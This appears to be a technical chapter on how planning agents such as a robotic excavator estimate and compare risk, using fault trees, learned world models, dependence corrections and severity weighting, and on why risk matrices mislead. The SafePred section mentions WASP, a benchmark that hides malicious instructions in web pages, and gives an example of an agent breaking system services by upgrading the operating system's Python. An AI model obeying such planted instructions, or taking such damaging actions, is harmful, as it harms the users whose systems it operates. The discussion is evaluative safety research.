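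The server's rules refer to properties instead of particular objects. One rule covers any plastic object near any strong heat source, so it applies to a bowl the robot has never encountered, if the robot recognises the material. Ertle uses illustrative estimates from five experts to show how to put numbers into the rule. On average, the experts put the chance of a fire at 10% when the bowl touches the plate, 2.4% at 5 centimetres and zero at 15 centimetres.

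Ertle's rule uses the upper end of a 99% confidence interval rather than these averages. This bound is 18.4% at contact, 4.3% at 5 centimetres and 1.0% at 10 centimetres, where it is three times the average. The margin is largest where experts disagree most, so it distorts the comparison between hazards, as a tilt limit set low for caution does.

Ertle demonstrated the scheme in simulations and on a robot. The thesis lists fault trees, decision trees and fitted curves as possible ways to compute the risk value, so the server could use fault trees like the excavator's with little change to the rest of the design.

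### Learning a model from data

Sometimes there is no simulator and no obvious table to fill in. An agent that edits files and changes settings on a computer can't derive the consequences from physics. It can use a world model, which learns from data to predict what follows each action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model's output as a probability distribution over the next state, observation, reward and safety cost, although some models produce only a single prediction.

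Many world models compress what they observe into internal numbers that have no individual meaning. A fault tree can't use these numbers because its basic events refer to named quantities such as tilt. The compression may also discard information that matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting the reward but differ in whether an action is safe.

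*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes its predictions in words instead of unnamed numbers. It is built for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the paper's opening example, an agent needs a newer version of Python for a project and upgrades the one that the operating system uses. The project now runs, so a check of the immediate result would show no problem. But system services that depended on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

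Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action could be undone. It then lists the policies these results would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

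Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They used OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, and WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a system that judges each action using only the current state.

| Safeguard | OS-Harm: obeyed the policies | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: obeyed the policies | WASP: completed the task |
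|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred and HarmonyGuard both took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. SafePred also used 86% more tokens (the units of text that language models process).

These results are only limited evidence that foresight makes agents safer. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carry long-term risks, and the unprotected agent broke a policy in just three of them. SafePred and a general safety prompt each reduced this to zero, though the agent completed almost none of the tasks with the prompt. When the safeguards only labeled recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so much of SafePred's advantage seems to come from the advice it gives after rejecting an action. The comparison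 also favored SafePred because Chen and colleagues took its policies from the papers that describe the two benchmarks.

The tests gave SafePred one candidate action at a time, so they measure how well it can reject and repair an action but not how well it can rank several. Ranking would need finer distinctions than a list of broken policies provides.

### Cause and effect in learned models

A learned model can predict well on its training data and still mislead an agent that acts differently from the people who produced the data. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) stresses the difference between a pattern in past data and the effect of deliberately changing something. Suppose an excavator's model learns from human drivers' records, and those drivers crossed steep slopes only when the ground felt firm. The records contain many steep crossings and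 few accidents. If they don't include how firm the ground was, the model will predict that steep slopes are safe, and the agent will drive onto soft ones.

Madapathi (2026) explains in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that ordinary prediction is enough to give the effect of an action if the model has access to the full state and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Causal structure can still help by dividing the model into small networks, one for each variable, that take only that variable's direct causes as input. An action replaces the network's output for the variable it sets. The model can then combine parts it learned separately to predict the result of a new combination of actions.

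To test this, Madapathi created seven artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables, where the true effect of every action is known. The planner simulates six candidate actions over three steps, drops any action whose predicted path breaks a safety condition, and picks the remaining action that scores best on the goal. If it drops all six, it does nothing and defers the decision. The safety condition always concerns a variable that other variables influence, so the model has to trace indirect effects.

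The scores below measure excess safety violations. A planner that simulates the true world scores 0, and one that assumes its actions change nothing scores 1.

| Test | Causal model | Best model without causal structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, actions that set one variable | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, actions that set two variables | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, actions that set one variable | 0.41 | 0.53 |
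| 20 variables, actions that set two variables | 0.40 | 0.54 |

For the smaller worlds, the causal model's advantage is clearest on actions that set two variables at once, which the training data did not contain. The gap in the first row could be due to chance, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The results for 20 variables come from only two worlds.

The choice of variables mattered more than the causal structure. When the same design had to learn its own internal variables, its scores for actions that set one variable rose to 0.68 and 0.90, which is worse than every model without causal structure. The model applied an action meant for the third real variable to its third internal variable, but nothing in the training made the two correspond. This favours models that predict named, measurable quantities, which a fault tree also needs.

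Even with the true causal links supplied, the score in the smaller worlds was 0.24, so most of the remaining error came from noisy data and an uncertain starting point. The artificial worlds also had the same mathematical form as the causal model, which gave the model an advantage it would not have on a building site. Madapathi has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations, because the earlier model had learned no causal links and the test required only direct effects.

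SafePred compares its predictions with written policies, and Madapathi's planner compares one variable with a threshold. Neither uses a fault tree, but one could replace the threshold in Madapathi's planner because its causal model already predicts named variables. The model would also have to produce a range of possible paths with probabilities. The planner now uses a single path for each action.

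### Why the chosen action looks safer than it is

A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. An action can have a good prediction because it is safe or because an error in the model makes it look safer than it is, and the search favours both equally. Wang and colleagues list this among the basic dangers of planning with a world model, but it also happens when the predictions come from tables or simulators.

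Suppose an excavator can cross a slope by several routes, each with a true toppling probability of 10%. For each route, the model's estimate is equally likely to be 6% or 14%, so the model is right on average. The agent takes the route with the lowest estimate.

| Routes compared | Average estimate for the chosen route | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 10% |
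| 30 | 6.0% | 10% |

With two routes, at least one has the low estimate three times out of four, so the average estimate for the chosen route is 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 14% = 8%. With 30 routes, the agent almost always finds one with a 6% estimate, so the wider search makes the prediction less accurate without making the excavator safer.

The error can also change the decision. Suppose the excavator has a sixth option, which is to reverse over ground it has already crossed, and the model correctly estimates the probability of toppling there at 8%. Reversing is the safest move, but the agent chooses it only if the estimates for all five other routes come out at 14%, which happens one time in 32. In the other 31 cases, it picks a route that looks safer but is more dangerous. A learned model tends to make its largest errors in situations that were rare in its training data, so the search can lead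 the agent to choose the moves whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately.

The model's estimates are correct on average, so checking it on all the routes would not reveal the error, which appears only among the routes the agent selects. One remedy is to pull each uncertain estimate towards the average for similar moves. Here the estimates of 6% and 14% contain no information about the differences between routes, so the agent should treat both as 10%, which makes reversing the better choice. Another remedy is to train several models and add a penalty where they disagree. Madapathi's planner makes no such correction, but Madapathi suggests that uncertainty estimates and wider safety margins would improve it.

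## Computing the probability of each hazard

After predicting the states an action could lead to, the agent uses the fault trees to compute the probability of each hazard. It can compute this exactly by checking the tree against every predicted state, or estimate it from only one probability per basic event. The estimate is much faster, but it can badly understate the probability when the basic events tend to occur together.

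### Exact and gate-by-gate evaluation

The exact method treats the tree as a yes-or-no test. For each state that could follow the action, the agent checks whether the top event is true, then adds up the probabilities of the states where it is:

P(hazard | a) = Σ P(s′ | a) × φ(s′)

Here φ(s′) is 1 if the tree is true in state s′ and 0 otherwise. Each s′ is a joint state, which gives a value to every variable, such as an 18-degree tilt at high speed on rugged ground. Seward and colleagues evaluate the tree this way for each of the four possible next states in their example of the excavator on rough terrain.

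The number of joint states grows quickly with the number of variables, which limits this method. The 2007 paper therefore also offers a shortcut that computes the probability of the hazard directly from the probabilities of the separate variables. With the standard gate formulas, the agent multiplies the input probabilities at each AND gate. At each OR gate, it takes one minus the product of the complements, as in the earlier collision example. It visits each gate once, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

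Gate-by-gate evaluation is exact if the basic events are independent and each appears only once in the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, gives an example that violates the second condition. A small aircraft has two engines and one fuel tank. An engine stops if its rotor fails, with probability 0.4, or if the tank is empty, with probability 0.3. The exact probability of losing both engines is 0.412. Gate-by-gate evaluation gives a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 for losing each engine and 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.336, for losing both. This is too low because the calculation treats the empty tank as two independent events, one for each engine.

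Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg corrects for repeated events by keeping a symbol for each one until the end of the calculation. If f is the probability of an empty tank, each engine stops with probability 0.4 + 0.6f. Multiplying the two gives 0.16 + 0.48f + 0.36f². Both factors in f² refer to the same empty tank, so f² becomes f, and the result is 0.16 + 0.84f, or 0.412 when f = 0.3. The method is fast when few events repeat. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every tree.

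Gate arithmetic can give different answers for logically equivalent trees. Suppose that the tilt is above the smaller limit (S) with probability 0.5, and that sudden rotation (R) and fast driving on rugged ground (V AND G) each have probability 0.2, all independent. The part of the toppling tree that covers rocking on a slope, S AND (R OR (V AND G)), gives 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, which is correct. Expanding the same logic into its cut sets repeats S, and gate arithmetic then gives 0.19.

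### When steep ground is also rugged

A violation of independence can do much more harm. Take the toppling tree and merge the causes of rocking into one event, so that the excavator topples if the tilt is above the limit, or if it is above the smaller limit and the machine is rocking. For one possible move, the agent predicts these probabilities:

- tilt above the limit: 0.02
- tilt above the smaller limit: 0.20, which includes the 0.02
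- rocking: 0.10

Gate arithmetic gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 for the AND gate and 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396 for toppling.

Now suppose that the steep ground on this site is also rugged. Rocking has a probability of 0.4 whenever the tilt is above the smaller limit, and only 0.025 elsewhere. Its overall probability is still 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10, so the inputs to the gate arithmetic do not change. The joint states do:

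| Tilt | Rocking | Probability if independent | Probability if steep ground is rugged | Toppling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both limits | no | 0.720 | 0.780 | no |
| Below both limits | yes | 0.080 | 0.020 | no |
| Between the limits | no | 0.162 | 0.108 | no |
| Between the limits | yes | 0.018 | 0.072 | yes |
| Above both limits | no | 0.018 | 0.012 | yes |
| Above both limits | yes | 0.002 | 0.008 | yes |

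The toppling rows add up to 0.038 in the independent case and 0.092 in the rugged case. The overlap between the two tilt limits causes only a small error, raising the probability from 0.038 to 0.0396. In the rugged case, the link between slope and rocking makes the true probability 2.3 times the agent's figure.

This error can change the agent's choice. If another route has a toppling probability of 0.06 and is otherwise equal, an agent using gate arithmetic will choose the slope, although the slope is more dangerous. The ranking can change because the error affects only moves that lead onto steep ground, whereas doubling the hazard probabilities of every move would leave their order unchanged.

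Fault tree analysts usually assume that basic events are independent. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) calls this a standard assumption, on the grounds that the gates capture all the dependencies. The assumption is reasonable for a plant where two pumps share a power supply, because the analyst can add the supply to the tree. But the excavator's basic events all describe one machine on one patch of ground, so dependence is normal. Dependence can also make events less likely to occur together. An agent that slows down on rugged ground will rarely be moving fast there, so multiplying the separate probabilities of high speed and rugged ground overstates the danger.

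Assuming independence can cause the largest relative error at AND gates. If two events have probabilities p and q and their relationship is unknown, the Fréchet bounds limit the probability that both occur to between the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. For probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, an AND gate can give anything from 0 to 0.10, and independence gives 0.02. An OR gate can give anything from 0.20 to 0.30, and independence gives 0.28. Since AND gates combine the failures of redundant protections, multiplying probabilities without checking for independence is most dangerous in designs that rely on backups.

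### Putting the dependence back

The simplest remedy is to condition on the shared cause. The agent evaluates the tree separately for each value of that cause, then weights the results by the probability of each value. In the example, it can condition on the tilt. Above both limits, toppling is certain under the tree's logic. The probability of toppling is 0.4 between the limits and zero below both. The total probability of toppling is 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.092.

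This works because two events that depend on each other only through a third become independent once the third's value is known (Tolo and Andrews, 2025, *Modelling complexity in system safety*). The number of times the tree must be evaluated grows quickly with the number of shared causes. One cause with three values requires three evaluations, but ten yes-or-no causes require 1,024.

A builder can also add the shared cause to the tree as a separate event. Suppose an excavator has two scanners, and each misses a person 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, both scanners miss with probability 0.0025. But if dust blinds both at once 1% of the time, each scanner's separate faults have a probability of about 0.0404, and both scanners miss with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404², or about 0.0116, which is more than four times as high. The dust now appears in the tree twice. Gate arithmetic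 would treat the two appearances as independent and still give 0.0025, so the agent needs a method that handles repeated events. Someone also has to identify dust as a cause and estimate how often it blinds the scanners.

For the excavator, a Bayesian network is the most natural choice. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees. Each gate becomes a variable whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. The 2007 transition model is already a Bayesian network, so a builder could attach the gates to it and compute the hazard probability in one calculation. The agent can get 0.092 this way only if the network links slope to ruggedness and the agent doesn't first reduce the prediction to separate probabilities. Exact calculation can still take too long in a large, densely connected network.

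When the tree is large, it helps to convert it into a binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For toppling, the first question is whether the tilt is above the smaller limit. If not, there is no hazard. If so, the next question is whether the tilt is also above the main limit. A yes leads to toppling, and a no leads to a final question, whether the machine is rocking, where a yes also leads to toppling. The two paths to toppling can't both occur, so the agent can add their probabilities.

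The diagram alone solves only the problem of repeated events. To handle dependence as well, Tolo and Andrews find groups of related events and use each group's joint probability along a path, while still multiplying the probabilities of events outside the groups. In this example, the path through both tilt limits has probability 0.02 and the path through rocking has probability 0.072, which again add up to 0.092. The joint probabilities can come from data or from a small separate model of the group, so the rest of the tree stays simple.

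The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. In *BDDs Strike Back*, Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) tested three programs on 215 fault trees, some with more than a thousand basic events. For the larger trees, one program's diagrams were sometimes more than ten times the size of another's, mainly because it ordered the questions differently. The largest diagram had over a million nodes, but most trees took less than a second to evaluate.

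These diagrams suit a planning agent because its trees do not change from one decision to the next. The builder can construct each diagram once, and the agent then only needs to enter new probabilities. Basgöze and colleagues' program evaluates a tree for 1,024 points in time at once, which made it more than ten times faster on large trees than a program that evaluated the points one by one. An agent could use the same technique to evaluate many candidate actions at once.

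### Adding up cut sets

Instead of computing the exact probability, many analysts use the rare-event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, as in the collision example. This sum is the first part of the exact inclusion–exclusion formula, which for two cut sets A and B is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The full formula has a term for every combination of cut sets, so a tree with 20 cut sets needs more than a million terms.

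*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes better estimates that need almost no extra computation. One multiplies together the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from 1, as at an OR gate. Another factors out any basic event that all the cut sets share before doing the same calculation. In the collision tree, the shared event is the person in the path, and factoring it out gives the exact answer, 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.0069.

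Vatn (2025) points out in *PK8200*, a Norwegian course text on risk modelling, that the estimates work well when the basic events have low probabilities. Component failures usually have low probabilities, but events defined by an agent's state variables often don't. Once the excavator is on an 18-degree slope, the probability that the tilt exceeds the smaller limit is close to 1. If sudden rotation then has a probability of 0.6 and fast driving on rugged ground 0.7, the cut set probabilities add up to 1.3, which can't be a probability. If the events are independent, the exact figure is 0.88.

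Analysts often describe the sum as conservative because it double-counts, but this holds only if the probability of each cut set is right. In the toppling example, multiplying within the cut sets gives 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.04, less than half the true figure of 0.092. With the correct joint probability of 0.08 for rocking above the smaller limit, the sum is 0.10, slightly above the true figure.

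The tighter bounds also fail for some trees in which an event can reduce the danger. Jahanian gives the example of a leaking gas pipe. If an isolation valve stays open, gas can collect and explode. If the valve closes, pressure builds up behind it and may burst the pipe, provided a relief valve also fails. When every failure probability is 0.05, the exact answer is 0.0025, but one supposed upper bound is 0.00249. The gap is tiny here but could be larger in a tree with more events. An excavator's emergency stop has the same double role, since it can prevent a collision but also set the machine rocking.

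### Order and timing

An ordinary fault tree records which events have occurred but not their order. Suppose the excavator has a spare scanner and a switch that brings it into use when the main scanner fails. If the switch and the main scanner both fail, the machine is blind only if the switch failed first. Otherwise the spare is already in use, and the switch fault does no harm. An AND gate counts both orders as dangerous, so if they are equally likely, it gives twice the true probability.

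Dynamic fault trees add gates for events that happen in sequence. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a given order. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2024) describes a SPARE gate as activating one backup after another until none is left. Analysts usually evaluate these gates by building a Markov model. Its states record what has failed and, where necessary, in what order, so the number of states can grow very rapidly.

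Basgöze and colleagues limit the computation by using Markov models only for the independent parts of a tree where order matters. They replace each of these parts with a single basic event of the same probability and evaluate the rest with a binary decision diagram. The method solved nearly all of 124 dynamic trees within a second and was often several orders of magnitude faster than using one Markov model for the whole tree. It assumes constant failure rates and no repairs, which fits equipment such as a scanner better than terrain such as a slope. For terrain hazards, an agent that simulates whole paths can check the order of events in each path.

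Even when the order of events does not matter, all the probabilities in an AND gate have to refer to the same moment or period. Jahanian considers two independent events that each occur about once in a hundred years and last five hours. They overlap about once in nine million years, but multiplying their yearly probabilities gives once in 10,000 years.

For a hardware fault, the agent therefore needs the probability that the part is in a failed state during the move under consideration. This depends on how long faults stay hidden. In Jahanian's example, a valve that fails 1.5 times per million hours and is tested once a year is out of order about 0.66% of the time, mostly because faults go undetected until the next test. If a monitor detected every fault at once and repairs took eight hours, the figure would be about 0.0012%. A brake on the excavator with the same failure rate would have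 a very different probability in the collision tree depending on whether the machine can test it.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The inputs so far have been exact numbers, but an agent rarely has enough data to estimate them that precisely. In the earlier example, the excavator toppled in 3 of 20 simulated runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.38. If it topples in none of the 20 runs, the estimate is zero, but a true probability of 0.14 would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

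One answer is to put intervals into the tree. Suppose the probability of a tilt above the limit is between 0.01 and 0.04, the probability of a tilt above the smaller limit is between 0.15 and 0.25, and the probability of rocking on such ground is between 0.2 and 0.6. In a tree where no event reduces the danger, the lowest inputs give the lowest result and the highest inputs give the highest:

- lowest: 0.01 + (0.15 − 0.01) × 0.2 = 0.038
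- highest: 0.04 + (0.25 − 0.04) × 0.6 = 0.166

Another route's toppling probability of 0.06 falls inside this range, so the agent can't tell which route is safer and may need to scan again.

An interval can also express uncertainty about dependence. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use an AND gate that takes a correlation ρ between the two events:

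P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ √(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)))

The gate cuts off any result outside the Fréchet bounds. In the toppling example, a correlation of 0.5 between steep ground and rocking gives a toppling probability of 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. A builder who knows only that the correlation is between 0 and 0.5 gets a range of 0.02 to 0.08. If the builder knows nothing about the correlation, the probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.12.

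Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also distinguish dependence between events from dependence between errors in their estimated probabilities. Suppose the figures for steepness and ruggedness both come from one survey. If the survey missed the worst parts of the site, both figures will be too low, even if steepness and ruggedness are unrelated on the ground. Treating the two errors as independent would make the final result look more certain than it is.

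A simpler option is to use a single pessimistic number for each input. This gives the agent one figure per hazard to compare, but Tolo and Andrews warn that conservative assumptions make the result conservative by an unknown amount. The amount also differs between hazards, because pessimism compounds at AND gates. Doubling every input doubles the probability of a cut set with one event, but multiplies that of a cut set with three independent events by eight. An agent with uniformly cautious inputs would therefore exaggerate the probability of accidents that need several faults more than that of accidents that need only one. It might avoid a well-protected route and choose one where a single fault can cause an accident.

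## Combining probability and severity into a risk score

Fault trees give the agent a probability for each hazard, but the agent can't tell which move is safest from these probabilities alone. A move that is less likely to hit somebody may be more likely to topple the machine. To compare moves, the agent multiplies each hazard's probability by its severity and adds the results. This sum equals the average harm from the move only if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each hazard and the severities are proportional to those harms.

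### From states to hazards

Seward and colleagues begin with states. The penalty for a state is the sum of the severities of all the hazards present in it, and a safe state has a penalty of zero. With severities written as positive numbers, the penalty for a next state s′ is

C(s′) = Σ Sev(h) × φₕ(s′)

where the sum runs over the hazards, and φₕ(s′) is 1 if the fault tree for hazard h is true in s′ and 0 otherwise. The risk score of an action is the average penalty over every state the agent may be in now and every state that could follow:

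Risk(a) = Σ Σ b(s) × T(s, a, s′) × C(s′)

Adding over the present states first turns b(s) × T(s, a, s′) into P(s′ | a), the predicted probability of each next state. Grouping the remaining terms by hazard instead of by state then gives

Risk(a) = Σ Sev(h) × [Σ P(s′ | a) × φₕ(s′)] = Σ Sev(h) × P(h | a)

The expression in square brackets is the exact probability of the hazard, so the agent needs only one probability and one severity per hazard.

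The hazards don't have to be independent for this step, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages (linearity of expectation). If a move has a 0.05 probability of a collision with severity 100 and a 0.10 probability of toppling with severity 40, its risk score is 0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 40 = 9. The table compares this score with the one calculated from the joint states for three different relationships between the hazards.

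| Relationship | Both occur | Collision only | Toppling only | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.7 + 4.5 + 3.8 = 9 |
| Together as often as possible | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 7 + 0 + 2 = 9 |
| Never together | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 + 5 + 4 = 9 |

Dependence between the basic events inside a tree still matters, because it changes the probability of the hazard. The rows also differ in the chance of suffering both accidents at once, which ranges from zero to 5%. The average doesn't reflect this difference, but it matters to anyone who uses a tail measure such as CVaR.

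### When severities do not add

The derivation assumes that the harm from two hazards occurring together is the sum of their separate harms. Suppose a person is standing just downhill of the excavator, which could run into them or topple onto them. Either accident would be fatal. Each has a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 100, so the risk score is 10. But if the two accidents always happen together, there is a 5% chance of one death, and the average harm is only 5. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.0975, and the average harm is 9.75. The average harm therefore depends on the correlation between the hazards, which it would not if their harms simply added.

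Counting the death twice can lead the agent to choose the more dangerous route. Another route with a single fatal hazard, at a probability of 0.08, has a risk score of 8. The agent would choose it over the first route, which scores 10, and so raise the chance of a death from 5% to 8%.

Two hazards can also be worse together than the sum indicates. A broken gas pipe may require a repair and an evacuation, and a toppled excavator may end up with a bent arm. But if the excavator topples beside the broken pipe with its engine running, it may cause an explosion. Neither severity number includes the explosion, so the sum leaves it out.

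Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, advise analysts to choose mutually exclusive categories of accident. For the person downhill, the categories would be a collision alone, toppling alone, and both together, each with a severity of 100. This solves the problem completely, but ten hazards have 1,023 possible combinations, so it is often easier to define the top event by the harm. A tree headed "person killed", with an OR gate joining the collision and the toppling, counts the death once. Damage to the machine can have its own tree. For the gas pipe, the builder can add the explosion as an extra hazard with its own severity.

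Using a single severity per hazard also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how bad an accident is. If every collision has a severity of 100, an agent that can't avoid a 1% chance of hitting someone has no safety reason to slow down. Separate top events for slow and fast collisions, with severities of perhaps 5 and 100, would give slowing down a lower risk score.

### The example in the 2007 paper

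Seward and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the excavator's choice between turning gently and driving straight ahead over rough ground. Each possible next state has a safety rating, which is higher for safer states.

| Move | Next state | Probability | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle turn | Smooth ground | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Gentle turn | Rough ground | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
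| Straight on | Very rough ground | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Straight on | Rough ground, person nearby | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The turn scores 0.66 and driving straight on scores 0.29, so the turn is safer.

All four ratings are positive, which does not fit the paper's definitions, where safe states have a value of zero and hazardous states have a negative value. The ratings are also graded, although no accident has happened in any of the four states, so they presumably reflect how likely an accident is as well as how bad it would be. The sign does not affect the choice here. Subtracting each rating from 1 turns it into a penalty and gives risk scores of 0.34 for the turn and 0.71 for driving straight on, so the moves stay in the same order.

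The sign of a state's rating would matter if the agent ignored unlikely outcomes to save time. A move looks more dangerous when the agent leaves out a state with a positive rating, and safer when it leaves out one with a penalty.

The nearby person hardly affects the result. If the state with a person nearby had the same 0.3 rating as very rough ground, driving straight on would score 0.30 instead of 0.29. A scale from 0 to 1 makes it hard to weight a possible death much more heavily than a rough ride.

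The calculation also covers only one possible present state of the excavator, which has a probability of 95%. Seward and colleagues say that the agent must repeat the scoring for every state it may be in and weight the results by their probabilities. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the remaining 5% can't change which action comes out ahead. The turn leads by 0.95 × (0.66 − 0.29), or about 0.35, and the other states can shift the comparison by at most 0.05.

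If penalties have no upper limit, those states could determine which action scores as safer. Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases the excavator is beside a trench, where the penalty is 20 for turning and 0.71 for driving straight on. The turn's risk score becomes 0.95 × 0.34 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.32, so driving straight on is safer. The turn stops being the safer action once its penalty in the unlikely states is about 7 points higher than that of driving straight on.

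### Money and injury-equivalents

The unit of severity is arbitrary, because multiplying every severity by ten would not change which move is safest. The ratios between severities do matter. If death has a severity of 100 and toppling has a severity of 40, the agent will accept up to 2.5 times as high a probability of toppling to avoid a given probability of death.

One way to set the ratios is to express injuries as fractions of a death, as governments do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2011) assigns a fraction to each level of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, an analysis of a proposed vehicle safety rule, derives its own fractions from the costs of crashes. The two sets of fractions are close for minor injuries but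 differ for serious ones.

| Injury | Department of Transportation | *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 0.0028 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 0.0437 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 0.0808 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 0.2008 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 0.6682 |
| Fatal | 1 | 1 |

The differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose one move has a 1% chance of a severe injury and another has a 0.4% chance of a critical one. With the department's weights, the risk scores are 0.00266 and 0.00237, so the second move is safer. With the other weights, the scores are 0.00201 and 0.00267, so the first move is safer.

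Measuring harm in money puts property damage and injuries on the same scale. The second analysis uses a comprehensive cost of $6,316,821 per death in 2009 dollars, so a $63,000 repair counts about as much as a 1% chance of a death. The figure comes from a study of the economic impact of crashes and was adjusted to reflect official guidance on the "value of a statistical life". Economists infer this value from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* adjusts it over time for inflation and changes in real income. If a builder updates repair costs but not the value of a life, the agent will gradually become more careful with its machine relative to people.

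Accident records may need converting before a builder can use them. *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026), from FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, converts injury severity ratings from a five-point scale to a seven-point one before assigning costs.

Setting severities involves moral choices, even if everyone gets the same number. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. A robot that used the doubled value would accept up to twice the probability of hitting an adult to avoid hitting a child.

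### Why ranks do not multiply

Many organisations avoid these questions by sorting harms into ordered classes, such as "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic", and numbering the classes. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning it gives the order of the classes but not the distances between them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that multiplication makes no sense on an ordinal scale. For example, class 4 is worse than class 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

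Suppose an agent compares two moves using severity and probability classes defined by its builder. The five severity classes increase tenfold at each step, from 1 for a scratch to 10,000 for a death. Probability class 1 means a one in 10,000 chance, class 2 means one in 1,000, and so on.

| Move | Harm | Probability | Classes multiplied | Classes added | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death (10,000, class 5) | 0.0001 (class 1) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
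| B | Broken bone (100, class 3) | 0.001 (class 2) | 6 | 5 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the classes makes move A look safer, although its average harm is ten times as high. Adding them ranks the moves correctly. Each class here is ten times the one below it, so adding classes is equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. But the agent can't add these totals across hazards without first converting the classes back into real quantities. Two hazards that each total 4 would come to 8, the same as one hazard 10,000 times as bad as either, although together they are only twice as bad as one of them.

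A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of probability and severity classes. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, so the matrix rates the ten-pound spill as the higher risk, even though the one-ounce leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week.

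Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can be worse than random when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as "high" in the matrix. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 has one high rating, so its risk level is medium, but its actual risk is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for each has no high rating, so its risk level is low, but its actual risk is 0.141. In this example, every hazard in the medium cells carries less risk than any hazard in the low cell.

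In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, although risks within the low class differed by a factor of 1,000. It rated a smaller risk above a larger one only when the researchers added four artificial data points to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

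That advice rules out matrices for a planning agent, because the agent uses the score to choose its actions. The pattern Cox describes is also likely to be common among an agent's options. Once the agent has discarded the moves likely to cause severe harm, many of the remaining choices are between rare, severe accidents and frequent, mild ones.

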